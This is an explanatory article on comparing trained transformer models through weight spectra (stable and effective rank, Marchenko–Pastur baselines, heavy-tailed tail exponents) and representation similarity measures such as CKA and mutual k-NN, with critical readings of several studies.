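# Comparing trained transformers by their weight spectra and the similarity of their representations

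## Weights, activations and the measures used to compare them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are stored in large matrices and stay the same from one text to the next. A layer's activations are the vectors it produces, which depend on the text.

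Several developers publish the weights of their models, including Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), Alibaba (Qwen) and the research group EleutherAI (Pythia), so anyone can download and examine them. Models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe form a model family. Researchers compare models across families mainly to find out whether separate training runs produce similar solutions. If they do, a finding about the internals of one model may hold for others; otherwise, researchers have to study each new model from scratch.

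### What a transformer layer contains

Every token position has its own running vector, and the length of that vector, the model's width d, stays the same from the first layer to the last. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it, in two steps. An attention block adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on the updated vector alone. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). With x for the vector that enters a layer, the equations in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) come to this:

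x_mid = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(Norm(x_mid))

Norm, a normalisation step, rescales a vector to a standard size before the block processes it, but leaves the copy in the residual stream unchanged.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the query, key and value matrices are d × d_h, where d_h is the width of one head, and the output matrix is d_h × d. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's vector by the query matrix to get a query, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by the key and value matrices to get keys and values. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score for the key's position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head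 multiplies each value by its position's number and adds up the results. The output matrix then turns this sum into a vector of length d, which is added to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to length d. These blocks hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. This matches the classic design, where the longer vector has length 4d. The two feed-forward matrices have 4d² entries each, for a total of 8d², while the four attention matrices have 4d² in total across all heads.

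Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives from this the formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. That makes it the natural place to collect activations. For example, Wolfram and Schein (2025) record the vector at the end of each layer in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*.

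### Why nobody can compare two families entry by entry

Suppose one model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and another has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. Their query matrices have different numbers of rows, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, and only the second model has a layer 35. Their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually differ too. If one keeps "unbelievable" whole and the other cuts it into three pieces, the same position number refers to different text in the two models from then on. Studies of activations avoid this mismatch by reducing each text to a single vector per layer. Wolfram and Schein use the vector at the last token, while *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) averages the vectors over all the tokens of a text.

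Matching sizes and tokenisers would still not be enough, because a model's internal coordinates are largely arbitrary. Suppose a column of weights (2, 1) acts on an activation (3, 1). The next part of the model receives only their inner product, 6 + 1 = 7. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2). Every entry has changed, but the inner product is still 1 + 6 = 7. The online notes *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) point out that a whole model also behaves identically if its residual stream is rotated and every matrix that connects to it is adjusted to match (provided the neighbouring matrices first absorb the normalisation's own per-coordinate weights). Inside a feed-forward block, the entries of the long middle vector can come in any order as long as the matrices on both sides follow the same order.

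*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version. If activations X pass directly into a weight matrix W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

In practice, the coordinates are not completely arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines evidence that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance, and tentatively attributes this to the per-coordinate scaling in Adam, a common training algorithm. But this does little to justify comparing models coordinate by coordinate, because coordinate 7 may be special in two models and relate to a different property of the text in each.

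A usable comparison therefore has to rest on quantities that such changes don't affect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing measures of activations by the operations that leave the score unchanged: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting them, rescaling everything by one factor, shifting everything by a constant vector, or applying any invertible linear map. Choosing a measure means choosing which of these operations to ignore, which is partly a judgement about which differences between networks are real.

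### Singular values and two measures of rank

For weights, the usual way out is the singular value decomposition, which every matrix has, whatever its shape. For a matrix W there are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … that W sends to perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, stretching them by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The factors are the singular values and the directions are the singular vectors. Together they rebuild the matrix, as in the sum that Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, uses:

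W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Rotating the inputs or outputs of W changes its singular vectors but not its singular values. Researchers can therefore compare a matrix's weight spectrum, which is its full set of singular values, between models with unrelated coordinates. They can't compare the singular vectors directly, because each model's vectors are expressed in its own coordinates.

Some changes to the weights alter their spectra without changing what the model computes. For example, doubling every entry of a head's value matrix and halving every entry of its output matrix leaves the head's computation exactly the same, but doubles the singular values of the first matrix and halves those of the second. This rescaling doesn't affect stable rank or effective rank, the two most common summaries of a spectrum, because they depend only on the ratios between singular values within each matrix.

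Both are attempts to count the directions that matter in a matrix. Ordinary rank, the number of singular values that are not zero, is little help with trained weights, because, as *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) observes, noise alone can make a matrix full-rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

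stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, starts from each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares, entropy being a measure of how evenly they are spread:

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) describes the two extremes of effective rank. If one singular value is far larger than the rest, the entropy is near zero and the effective rank is near 1. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, the effective rank equals their number. Stable rank takes the same values in both cases.

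The stable rank and the effective rank can differ widely between these extremes. Take a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares are 16, 4, 4 and 1, so the stable rank is 25/16, or 1.56. Their shares of the total are 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which have an entropy of 1.27, so the effective rank is e^1.27, or about 3.6. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the matrix is described as having one and a half directions that matter or as using nearly all four.

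The gap arises because stable rank squares the singular values and divides by the largest, which shrinks the contribution of the small ones. The gap can be much wider in large matrices. For example, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, stable rank is 1.99 and effective rank is about 88. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses effective rank because stable rank can be near one even when many directions are active, if a single singular value dominates. Stable rank is better for measuring how far one direction stands out, and effective rank is better for judging how much of the matrix would be missing if only a few directions remained.

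Stable rank never exceeds effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) states. This follows because 1/p₁ lies between them. No σᵢ is larger than σ₁, so each σᵢ² is at most σ₁σᵢ, and stable rank is at most (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)/σ₁, which is 1/p₁. Entropy is the average of log(1/pᵢ), weighted by the shares, and none of those terms is smaller than log(1/p₁), so effective rank is at least 1/p₁. For the values 4, 2, 2 and 1, stable rank is 1.56, 1/p₁ is 2.25 and effective rank is 3.57.

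Papers also define "effective rank" differently, so the same singular values can correctly give different results. Yunis uses the term for the entropy itself, without the exponential, which gives 1.27 instead of 3.57 for the same four numbers. For activations, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the usual formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the activations' singular values. If those singular values were 4, 2, 2 and 1, the effective rank would be 2.72.

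Papers also differ in how they combine measurements of single matrices into one for the whole model. Andriianov and colleagues average the effective ranks, weighting each by its matrix's smaller dimension, and leave out the token embeddings and the output head. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* weights each matrix by its number of parameters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* adds up four effective ranks per layer and treats the query, key and value projections as a single matrix, whose spectrum need not resemble that of any of its parts. Models of different widths are harder to compare because a larger matrix can have a higher rank, so some authors give effective rank as a percentage of the maximum.

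Even then, the number needs a baseline for comparison. A matrix of random numbers already has unequal singular values, and the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts their spread from the matrix's shape and the variance of its entries. Other studies ignore most of the spectrum and fit a tail exponent, which describes how quickly the largest values become rarer as they increase.

### Gram matrices and centred kernel alignment

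A model produces one activation vector for each input, and each model has its own coordinates, so vectors from different models can't be compared directly. Kornblith and colleagues used an approach from neuroscience that measures how similar the inputs' activations are to one another within each model, then compares those similarities between models.

One layer's activations for n inputs form a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. A layer of another model gives a table Y for the same inputs in the same order. X and Y may have different numbers of columns. The Gram matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of rows of X. It is n × n however wide the model is, and rotating the activations does not change it, because rotation preserves inner products.

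Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a measure of how similar two such Gram matrices are. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, lay out the steps. Centring removes the average activation, so that an offset common to all inputs has no effect. Then one multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the size of each matrix. If one thinks of each Gram matrix as a single list of n² numbers, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Kornblith and colleagues show that for centred X and Y it can also be computed from the columns:

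CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator sums the squared inner products of every column of X with every column of Y, so it is large when the coordinates of one layer vary together with those of the other, regardless of which coordinates match. The score runs from 0 to 1. Many papers write the formula using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which some define with a factor of 1/(n − 1)², but this factor cancels in the ratio.

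A simple example has one feature per model and three inputs. One model gives the values x = (1, 0, −1) and the other gives y = (1, −1, 0), both of which already average zero. The inner product of x and y is 1, and that of each with itself is 2, so CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The ordinary correlation between x and y is 1/2, and CKA equals the square of the correlation whenever each model has a single feature. Because of the squaring, flipping the sign of y doesn't change CKA. This is right, since a network could carry the same information with the sign reversed.

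A CKA score needs to be compared with a chance baseline. Here, the average CKA over all six possible orders of the three values of y is 0.5, so little should be read into the score of 0.25.

CKA does not change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but a general invertible linear map does change it, even though a following weight matrix could undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues intended this sensitivity. They prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank set of activations once the width reaches the number of inputs. With a width of 4,096 and 2,000 texts, such a measure could not be used to distinguish layers. Because CKA depends on the relative scale of different directions, those in which the activations vary a lot account for most of the score, as rewriting CKA in terms of each layer's principal directions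 shows.

### Nearest neighbours and matching depths

CKA takes every pair of inputs into account, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues doubt that this is always wanted, and give the example of an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact degree of similarity may not be critical. Their alternative, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN), uses only the closest inputs. For each text one finds the k other texts whose activations lie nearest in one model, does the same in the other model, and counts the texts that appear on both lists. The score is the average of that count over all texts, divided by k:

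mutual k-NN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ N_y(i)| / k

Nₓ(i) and N_y(i) are the sets of neighbours of text i in the two models. If k is 3 and the sets for some text are {B, C, F} and {C, F, G}, that text contributes 2/3. The order of the neighbours doesn't matter. Wolfram and Schein use k = 10 and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two activations but not on their lengths.

A related measure, k-NN Jaccard similarity, divides the overlap by the number of distinct texts across the two lists, here 2/4, so it gives lower scores for the same activations. Huh and colleagues describe mutual k-NN in a summary table as intersection over union, which is the Jaccard version, but their formula divides by k.

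CKA and mutual k-NN can give very different results. If two models both place all computer code far from all prose, but arrange the texts within each group in unrelated ways, CKA will be close to 1 because the gap between the groups dominates the Gram matrices. Mutual k-NN will be close to the level expected by chance within a group. Mutual k-NN can also be high while CKA is low, if both models form the same small clusters of texts but arrange the clusters differently.

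Either measure compares one layer with another, so comparing two models requires choosing which layers to pair. A matched-depth comparison pairs layers at equal normalised depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its model. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 both have a normalised depth of 0.5. This pairing assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a deeper model goes through the same stages as a shallower one, stretched evenly over more layers. Wolfram and Schein avoid this assumption by scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other, which gives 1,344 scores for models with 32 and 42 layers. Huh and colleagues also score all pairs but keep only the maximum, which needs no assumption about depth but selects the most favourable of many scores.

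### Learned features, and three questions to keep apart

A learned feature is a property of the input that a trained model represents and uses, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is a question. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, where the inner product of the activation with that direction is large when the property is present. They use directions rather than single coordinates because the coordinate axes can be rotated freely. This view fits the additive structure of the residual stream. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that features there can be viewed as linear combinations of the outputs of all earlier components.

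The definition has two parts because it may be possible to read a property, such as the language of a text, from a layer's activations even though nothing later in the model depends on it. To show that the model uses the property, one has to change the activation along the corresponding direction and see whether the output changes.

Two models can be similar in the shape of their weights, in how they arrange the same inputs, or in the features they use. Weight spectra provide evidence about the first kind of similarity, and CKA and mutual k-NN about the second. None of these measures tests directly for shared features.

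Similar spectra are very weak evidence that two models arrange their inputs in similar ways. Replacing all of a matrix's singular vectors with random perpendicular ones leaves its spectrum unchanged, but the new matrix computes something unrelated. Two models can also produce the same activations in the residual stream from weights with different spectra, as in the example of the head with the doubled value matrix and the halved output matrix.

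Inferring features from arrangement is just as unsafe, as a toy example with CKA shows. Suppose one layer carries two uncorrelated features, with variances 100 and 1, and a layer in another model carries only the stronger one. CKA is 0.99995, although the second layer lacks a feature. If the second layer instead carries both features with their variances swapped, the two layers contain the same information, but CKA falls to 0.02. Real layers have thousands of directions and usually won't be this extreme, but a low-variance direction can still matter a great deal to the output if a later weight matrix amplifies it.

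Comparing models by their outputs is different from comparing their weights or activations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the difference. But two models can reach the same outputs through dissimilar activations. Their outputs may also match on a given set of inputs because those inputs are easy.

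## Testing transformer weights against random matrices

A weight matrix begins training as random numbers, and the singular values of a large random matrix are almost completely predictable. Researchers use that prediction as a baseline for weight spectra, so they need neither the original random weights, which developers rarely publish, nor any text to run through the model. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), a study of image classifiers, treats the baseline as a "zero information hypothesis". Training has presumably stored information wherever a trained matrix departs from the baseline, and the rest of the matrix is presumably still random.

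### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n. (Transposing a matrix leaves its singular values alone, so this covers every shape.) Its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967 puts nearly all its singular values between two edges:

lower edge = s√n · (1 − √(m/n))

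upper edge = s√n · (1 + √(m/n))

Between the edges, the law gives the density of singular values at x as

density(x) = √((upper² − x²)(x² − lower²)) / (π s² m x)

The entries don't have to be normally distributed, because only their variance enters the formula.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02 has s√n = 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 and m/n = 1, so its singular values run from 0 to 2.56. Their density is a quarter circle that is highest at zero. A 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with the same s has √(m/n) = 0.5, so its singular values run from 0.64 to 1.92.

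Key matrices can be square or rectangular. Llama 2 7B has a square key matrix in each layer when all heads are combined. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four query heads shares one key head, which reduces the key matrix to 1,024 by 4,096. The two models' key matrices therefore have different spectra even before training.

Stable rank and effective rank also depend on the matrix's shape. The squared singular values of a random matrix add up to about mns², and dividing by the square of the upper edge gives a stable rank of m / (1 + √(m/n))². This is 4,096/4 = 1,024 for the square matrix and 1,024/2.25, or about 455, for the smaller one. Integrating over the density gives effective ranks of roughly 3,300 and 990. Differences in raw rank between families with different key and value widths therefore partly reflect matrix shape. Expressing the ranks as percentages of the maximum rank does not remove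 this effect, and it reverses the order. The square matrix has 25% of its maximum stable rank and 80% of its maximum effective rank, against 44% and 97% for the smaller one.

Researchers treat a departure from the law as a trace of training because a trained matrix can be thought of as a random part plus a learned part. If training strengthens a few directions a great deal and barely changes the others, most singular values stay between the predicted edges and a few, the outliers, move outside. The law requires the standard deviation of the random part alone, but researchers have to estimate it from weights that contain both parts. Strong learned directions inflate the estimate, which raises the predicted upper edge and can hide weaker outliers.

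### Which matrices depart from the law

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow applied this test to transformers in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024), and published a later version of the paper as *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025). They tested BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from three different developers. BERT is an older Google model that learned to fill in missing words.

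In BERT and Llama, the query matrices have many singular values above the upper edge expected for random matrices, while the attention output matrices have few. On a scale where the upper edge for a random square matrix is 2, singular values of 2.5 are common in the query matrices and rare in the attention output matrices. BERT's key matrices resemble its query matrices, while its value matrices stay close to random, like its attention output matrices. Overall, Llama's weights differ more from the random baseline than BERT's. Staats and colleagues take this as a sign of more effective learning, but the two models also differ in size, training data and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

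Outliers at the small end can occur only when the range expected for a random matrix has a lower edge above zero, which it doesn't for a square matrix. They appear in the feed-forward blocks, whose matrices are much longer on one side. The first feed-forward matrix in BERT's first block has outliers at both ends. In Pythia, both the up projection, which lengthens the vector, and the down projection, which shortens it again, have outliers at the small end.

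A second test uses the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length n follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. For each singular vector, Staats and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its entries and that of this normal distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). They compared this gap with the gaps for simulated random vectors to get a p-value, then averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. For a random matrix, these averages are around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the 15 values are independent (the paper gives 0.05).

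The low p-values mostly occur where expected, at the large end of the spectrum for BERT's query and attention output matrices and at the small end for its first feed-forward matrix. The attention output matrix in block 20 of Llama is more surprising because its singular vectors depart from randomness at both ends, even though matrices of this type have few outlying singular values. A matrix can therefore have non-random singular vectors even when its singular values look close to those of a random matrix.

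Unlike the first test, the second depends on the model's coordinates. Rotating the residual stream at random would make the entries of any singular vector look normally distributed, even one that training had shaped completely. A low p-value is therefore evidence of structure relative to the model's own axes, but a high one is only weak evidence that training did not shape the vector.

Pooling all the heads of a layer into one matrix hides further variation between heads. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* examines the product of the query and key matrices for single heads of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. This product needs its own random baseline, because the spectrum of a product of two random matrices doesn't follow the law for a single random matrix. Head 6 in layer 7 stays close to that baseline, while head 0 in layer 1 has eigenvalues far above it.

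The departures also grow more complicated during training. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models using the open OLMo 2 design for different lengths of time. After 20 billion tokens, the attention heads had begun to develop a smooth tail of large singular values. From 100 billion tokens, their spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power-law tail describes well. The feed-forward matrices kept the simpler shape throughout.

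### Comparing weight directions with activations

An outlier shows that a matrix stretches some direction by an unusual amount, but not that this direction is related to the model's inputs. To test for a relation, Staats and colleagues ran text through the model and recorded the activations x that enter each matrix. They averaged xxᵀ over all tokens and called the result the activation covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how large the activations are along it. For BERT, the text came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

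Each of the weight matrix's input singular vectors v₁, v₂, … then gets a score, which is its largest inner product with any eigenvector f of the covariance matrix:

overlap of vₖ = max over j of (vₖ · fⱼ)

A score of 1 means that the weight direction and a data direction coincide. Unrelated directions also score above zero, because the score is the best of many matches. When signs are ignored, since they are arbitrary, the typical maximum for two unrelated sets of directions is about 0.12 at BERT's width of 768 and about 0.06 at a width of 4,096.

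The overlap is high mainly where the spectrum departs from the law. In BERT's first feed-forward matrix, only the singular vectors whose singular values lie outside the law's two edges closely match the data directions. BERT's query and key matrices show substantial overlap, while its value and attention output matrices show little. In block 5 of Llama, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values overlap with data directions in every matrix type except the attention output. The singular values alone could not have revealed this overlap in the query matrix, because that matrix is square and none of its singular values can lie below the lower edge.

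Pythia's published training checkpoints show when the overlap appears. At the end of training, block 15 has an overlap at the largest singular values of the attention output matrix but none at the smallest singular values of the down projection. Block 10 ends with the reverse pattern, but it resembled block 15 at earlier checkpoints. So in block 10, the smallest singular values of the down projection came to match the data late in training, after the attention output's overlap had appeared but before it disappeared. Staats and colleagues likewise expect small singular values in rectangular matrices to matter most in the later stages of training.

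This is good evidence that the departures are connected to the data, since nothing in the random baseline would align a weight direction with an activation direction. It is weaker evidence about features, because some alignment would follow from almost any training that moves the weights far enough. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products of an error vector with an input activation, so each plain gradient step adds directions taken from the inputs. The covariance matrix is also computed without subtracting the average activation, so a leading eigenvector may mostly describe an offset common to all texts. And because the score is the maximum over all eigenvectors, it can be high for a direction along which the activations are tiny.

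### Removing parts of the spectrum

To test whether the model depends on these directions, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, rebuilt the matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

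In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity a great deal for every matrix type. For the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. But for the up and down projections, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

This reversal is the study's central result. Earlier work on image classifiers had concluded that learned information may be concentrated only in the largest singular values, and standard compression methods keep those and discard the rest. But a direction's contribution to the output is its singular value multiplied by the size of the activation along it. A singular value of 0.4 acting on an activation component of 20 contributes 8, while one of 1.3 acting on a component of 1 contributes 1.3. The overlap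 between data directions and the singular vectors with small singular values makes such cases plausible. *Small Singular Values Matter* also offers a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors at the small end of the spectrum can carry more information than those further up.

Comparisons between matrix types are less reliable because they also depend on shape. The smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 0.08% of the sum of squares in a random square matrix, and about 3.3% in a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, like Pythia's up and down projections. Removing the smallest tenth would therefore change a projection more than a square matrix, even in an untrained model. But shape can't explain why the smallest tenth of a projection's singular values matters more than the middle, since the middle values are larger.

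### Small singular values and fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, training it further to answer those questions, and removed tenths of the spectrum from all its matrices except the embeddings. They did this in two orders.

| What they removed | Removal, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then removal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | Accuracy falls significantly | Accuracy falls to near random guessing |
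| Smallest tenth | Accuracy stays within the spread of five random seeds | Accuracy falls sharply |

*Small Singular Values Matter* reports in its abstract that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important through fine-tuning, and use this to reconcile two earlier results. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned before pruning and found the small values critical, while Sharma and colleagues (2023) pruned without further fine-tuning and saw gains.

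However, only the model whose small singular values are removed before fine-tuning gets a full round of training in which to repair the damage. That repair could explain the difference in accuracy, even if the small singular values were just as important before fine-tuning. Pythia's up and down projections fit this reading, because their smallest singular values already mattered without any fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same amount of training after the removal. The paper also suggests that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, but a test on yes-or-no questions falls well short of showing this.

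Evidence from other models is mixed. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small project on DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), finds that the smallest singular values are critical early in fine-tuning but matter less after longer training. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning mainly amplifies the largest singular values and leaves the rest largely unchanged.

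That last finding is compatible with harm from removing the small singular values, because a singular value can stay the same size while its singular vectors change direction. This happens easily where singular values are close together. The 4,096 singular values of the square matrix in the earlier example are on average 0.0006 apart, so a small change to the matrix can thoroughly mix the singular vectors of neighbouring values.

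Borodin and colleagues found the same division between singular values and singular vectors on a larger scale. They continued to train OLMo 2 models on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text, and the weight spectra hardly changed. When they restored the singular values from before this training but kept the new singular vectors, the quality of the models did not change. What the models had learned about mathematics was therefore in the singular vectors, and comparing the spectra before and after training would have missed it.

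They also report that the vectors that turned most were near peaks in the spectra. This may partly be an artefact. A peak consists of many nearly equal singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors can turn within their shared space without changing the matrix much.

### Initialising new models from typical spectra

If trained models tend to end up with similar spectra, starting a new model with such a spectrum might help it learn. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, first looked for the common pattern in eleven published models with the GPT-2 design. The models differ in size, tokeniser and training text, and include English, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Turkish models.

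They calculated the effective rank and Frobenius norm of every matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values and measures a matrix's overall size. After they standardised each model's values, the models' curves across depth looked alike. The norms of the attention output and down projection matrices rose almost linearly with depth, and their effective ranks dropped in the last few layers. The other matrices showed the same trends more weakly.

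This is compatible with Staats and colleagues' finding that attention output matrices are the closest to random, because a matrix can grow with depth without developing outliers. A bigger concern is that Garbers and Oh judged the similarity from plots, without a statistical test. Also, if any of the eleven models began as a copy of another, their spectra would match for that reason, because further training changed OLMo 2's spectra very little.

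Garbers and Oh then trained a 24-layer model on about six billion tokens from several sets of starting weights. The standard method draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, or smaller for matrices that write to the residual stream. One alternative matches the typical sizes of trained matrices at each depth, a second also makes the singular values fall off more steeply, and a third then rescales each type of matrix to its size in the trained models. For comparison, they also started from the weights of a Chinese GPT-2 model, with new token embeddings.

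| Starting point | Perplexity on validation text | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Grammar test (BLiMP), % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.68 | 51.9 | 80.0 |
| Weights of a Chinese model | 21.68 | 49.4 | 80.9 |
| Typical sizes | 22.06 | 51.3 | 76.2 |
| Typical sizes and steeper spectrum | 22.24 | 53.8 | 80.6 |
| The same, rescaled | 21.93 | 52.1 | 80.0 |

None of the three imitations beat the standard method on the validation text. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the small differences could be noise. Training also partly overwrote the imposed spectra, moving them towards the usual trained shape whatever their starting point.

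The result counts against the idea that trained weights are useful because of their spectrum alone, but it is not a strong test of that idea, for two reasons. First, even the trained weights only tied with the standard method on the validation text, so after six billion tokens there may have been little advantage left to detect. Second, the rule for the steeper spectrum does not closely follow the pattern it was meant to copy. It multiplies the i-th of n singular values by exp(−5(1 − z)i/n), where z is relative depth. If z runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, the rule compresses the early layers most and the last layer not at all, whereas in the trained models effective rank dropped in the late layers.

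### What a departure from randomness leaves open

The size of an outlier and its pair of directions do not show what property of the text it represents. To identify a feature, a researcher would still have to find which inputs produce large activations along the direction and intervene on that direction alone. Removing a tenth of all singular values at once cannot do this, because it deletes hundreds of directions in every large matrix. Outliers in the query matrices of both BERT and Llama therefore show only that training changed the same type of matrix in both models, and the directions could represent quite different things.

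Some departures from the law may not reflect learned directions. The law assumes that all entries have the same variance. If training makes some rows larger than others, the spectrum spreads beyond the predicted edges even when the entries are otherwise independent. Joining query, key and value matrices of different scales into one matrix, as Garbers and Oh do, can have the same effect. Staats and colleagues attribute much of the spectrum's shape in Llama's attention output matrices to regularisation, which keeps weights small during training.

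A matrix's spectral statistics also don't reliably show how much the model depends on it. Borodin and colleagues reset attention heads, one after another, to their state before the mathematics training and tracked the loss of accuracy. Ordering the heads by simple spectral measures, including the fitted tail exponent, worked about as well as ordering them at random.

A spectrum that matches the law is equally weak evidence that nothing was learned. Suppose training adds one direction of strength t to the random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so that an input of length 1 along v gains an output of length t along u. According to random matrix theory, this addition produces an outlier only if t exceeds s√n, which is 1.28. The random weights turn the same input into an output of length about 1.28. A learned response of 1.2 would therefore be almost as large as the random output but would leave no outlier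 in the spectrum.

A network can depend even on a matrix that has learned nothing. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and in one of them froze the first two layers at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the frozen one did no better than random guessing, because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random ones.

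## Ranking language models by the tail of their weight spectra

Comparing a weight matrix with a random one can show that training changed it, but not whether the result is good. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have argued since 2018 that the weights also contain evidence of a model's quality. They summarize the largest eigenvalues of each matrix with a single number, the tail exponent, and treat low exponents as a sign of a well-trained model. If this held across model families, anyone could rank published language models without running them on any text. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to 499 models.

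### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Martin and Mahoney set out their theory in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In the trained image and language models they examined, the eigenvalues thinned out gradually, roughly following a power law, whereas those of a random matrix stop at a sharp upper edge. A follow-up, *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), reports such heavy tails in nearly every architecture, across almost 7,500 weight matrices.

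Regularisation is anything that stops a network from fitting the noise in its training data. According to the theory, training creates correlations among a weight matrix's entries, and these regularise the network without an added penalty. Stronger correlations produce a heavier tail, so a heavier tail should mean a better model.

In a power law, the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^−α, where α is the tail exponent. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. In *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Hinrichs state that models with smaller exponents tend to be better, at least between 2 and 6. They treat 2 as a critical value on the grounds that the variance becomes infinite below it. For a density of this form, however, the variance becomes infinite at 3 and the mean at 2.

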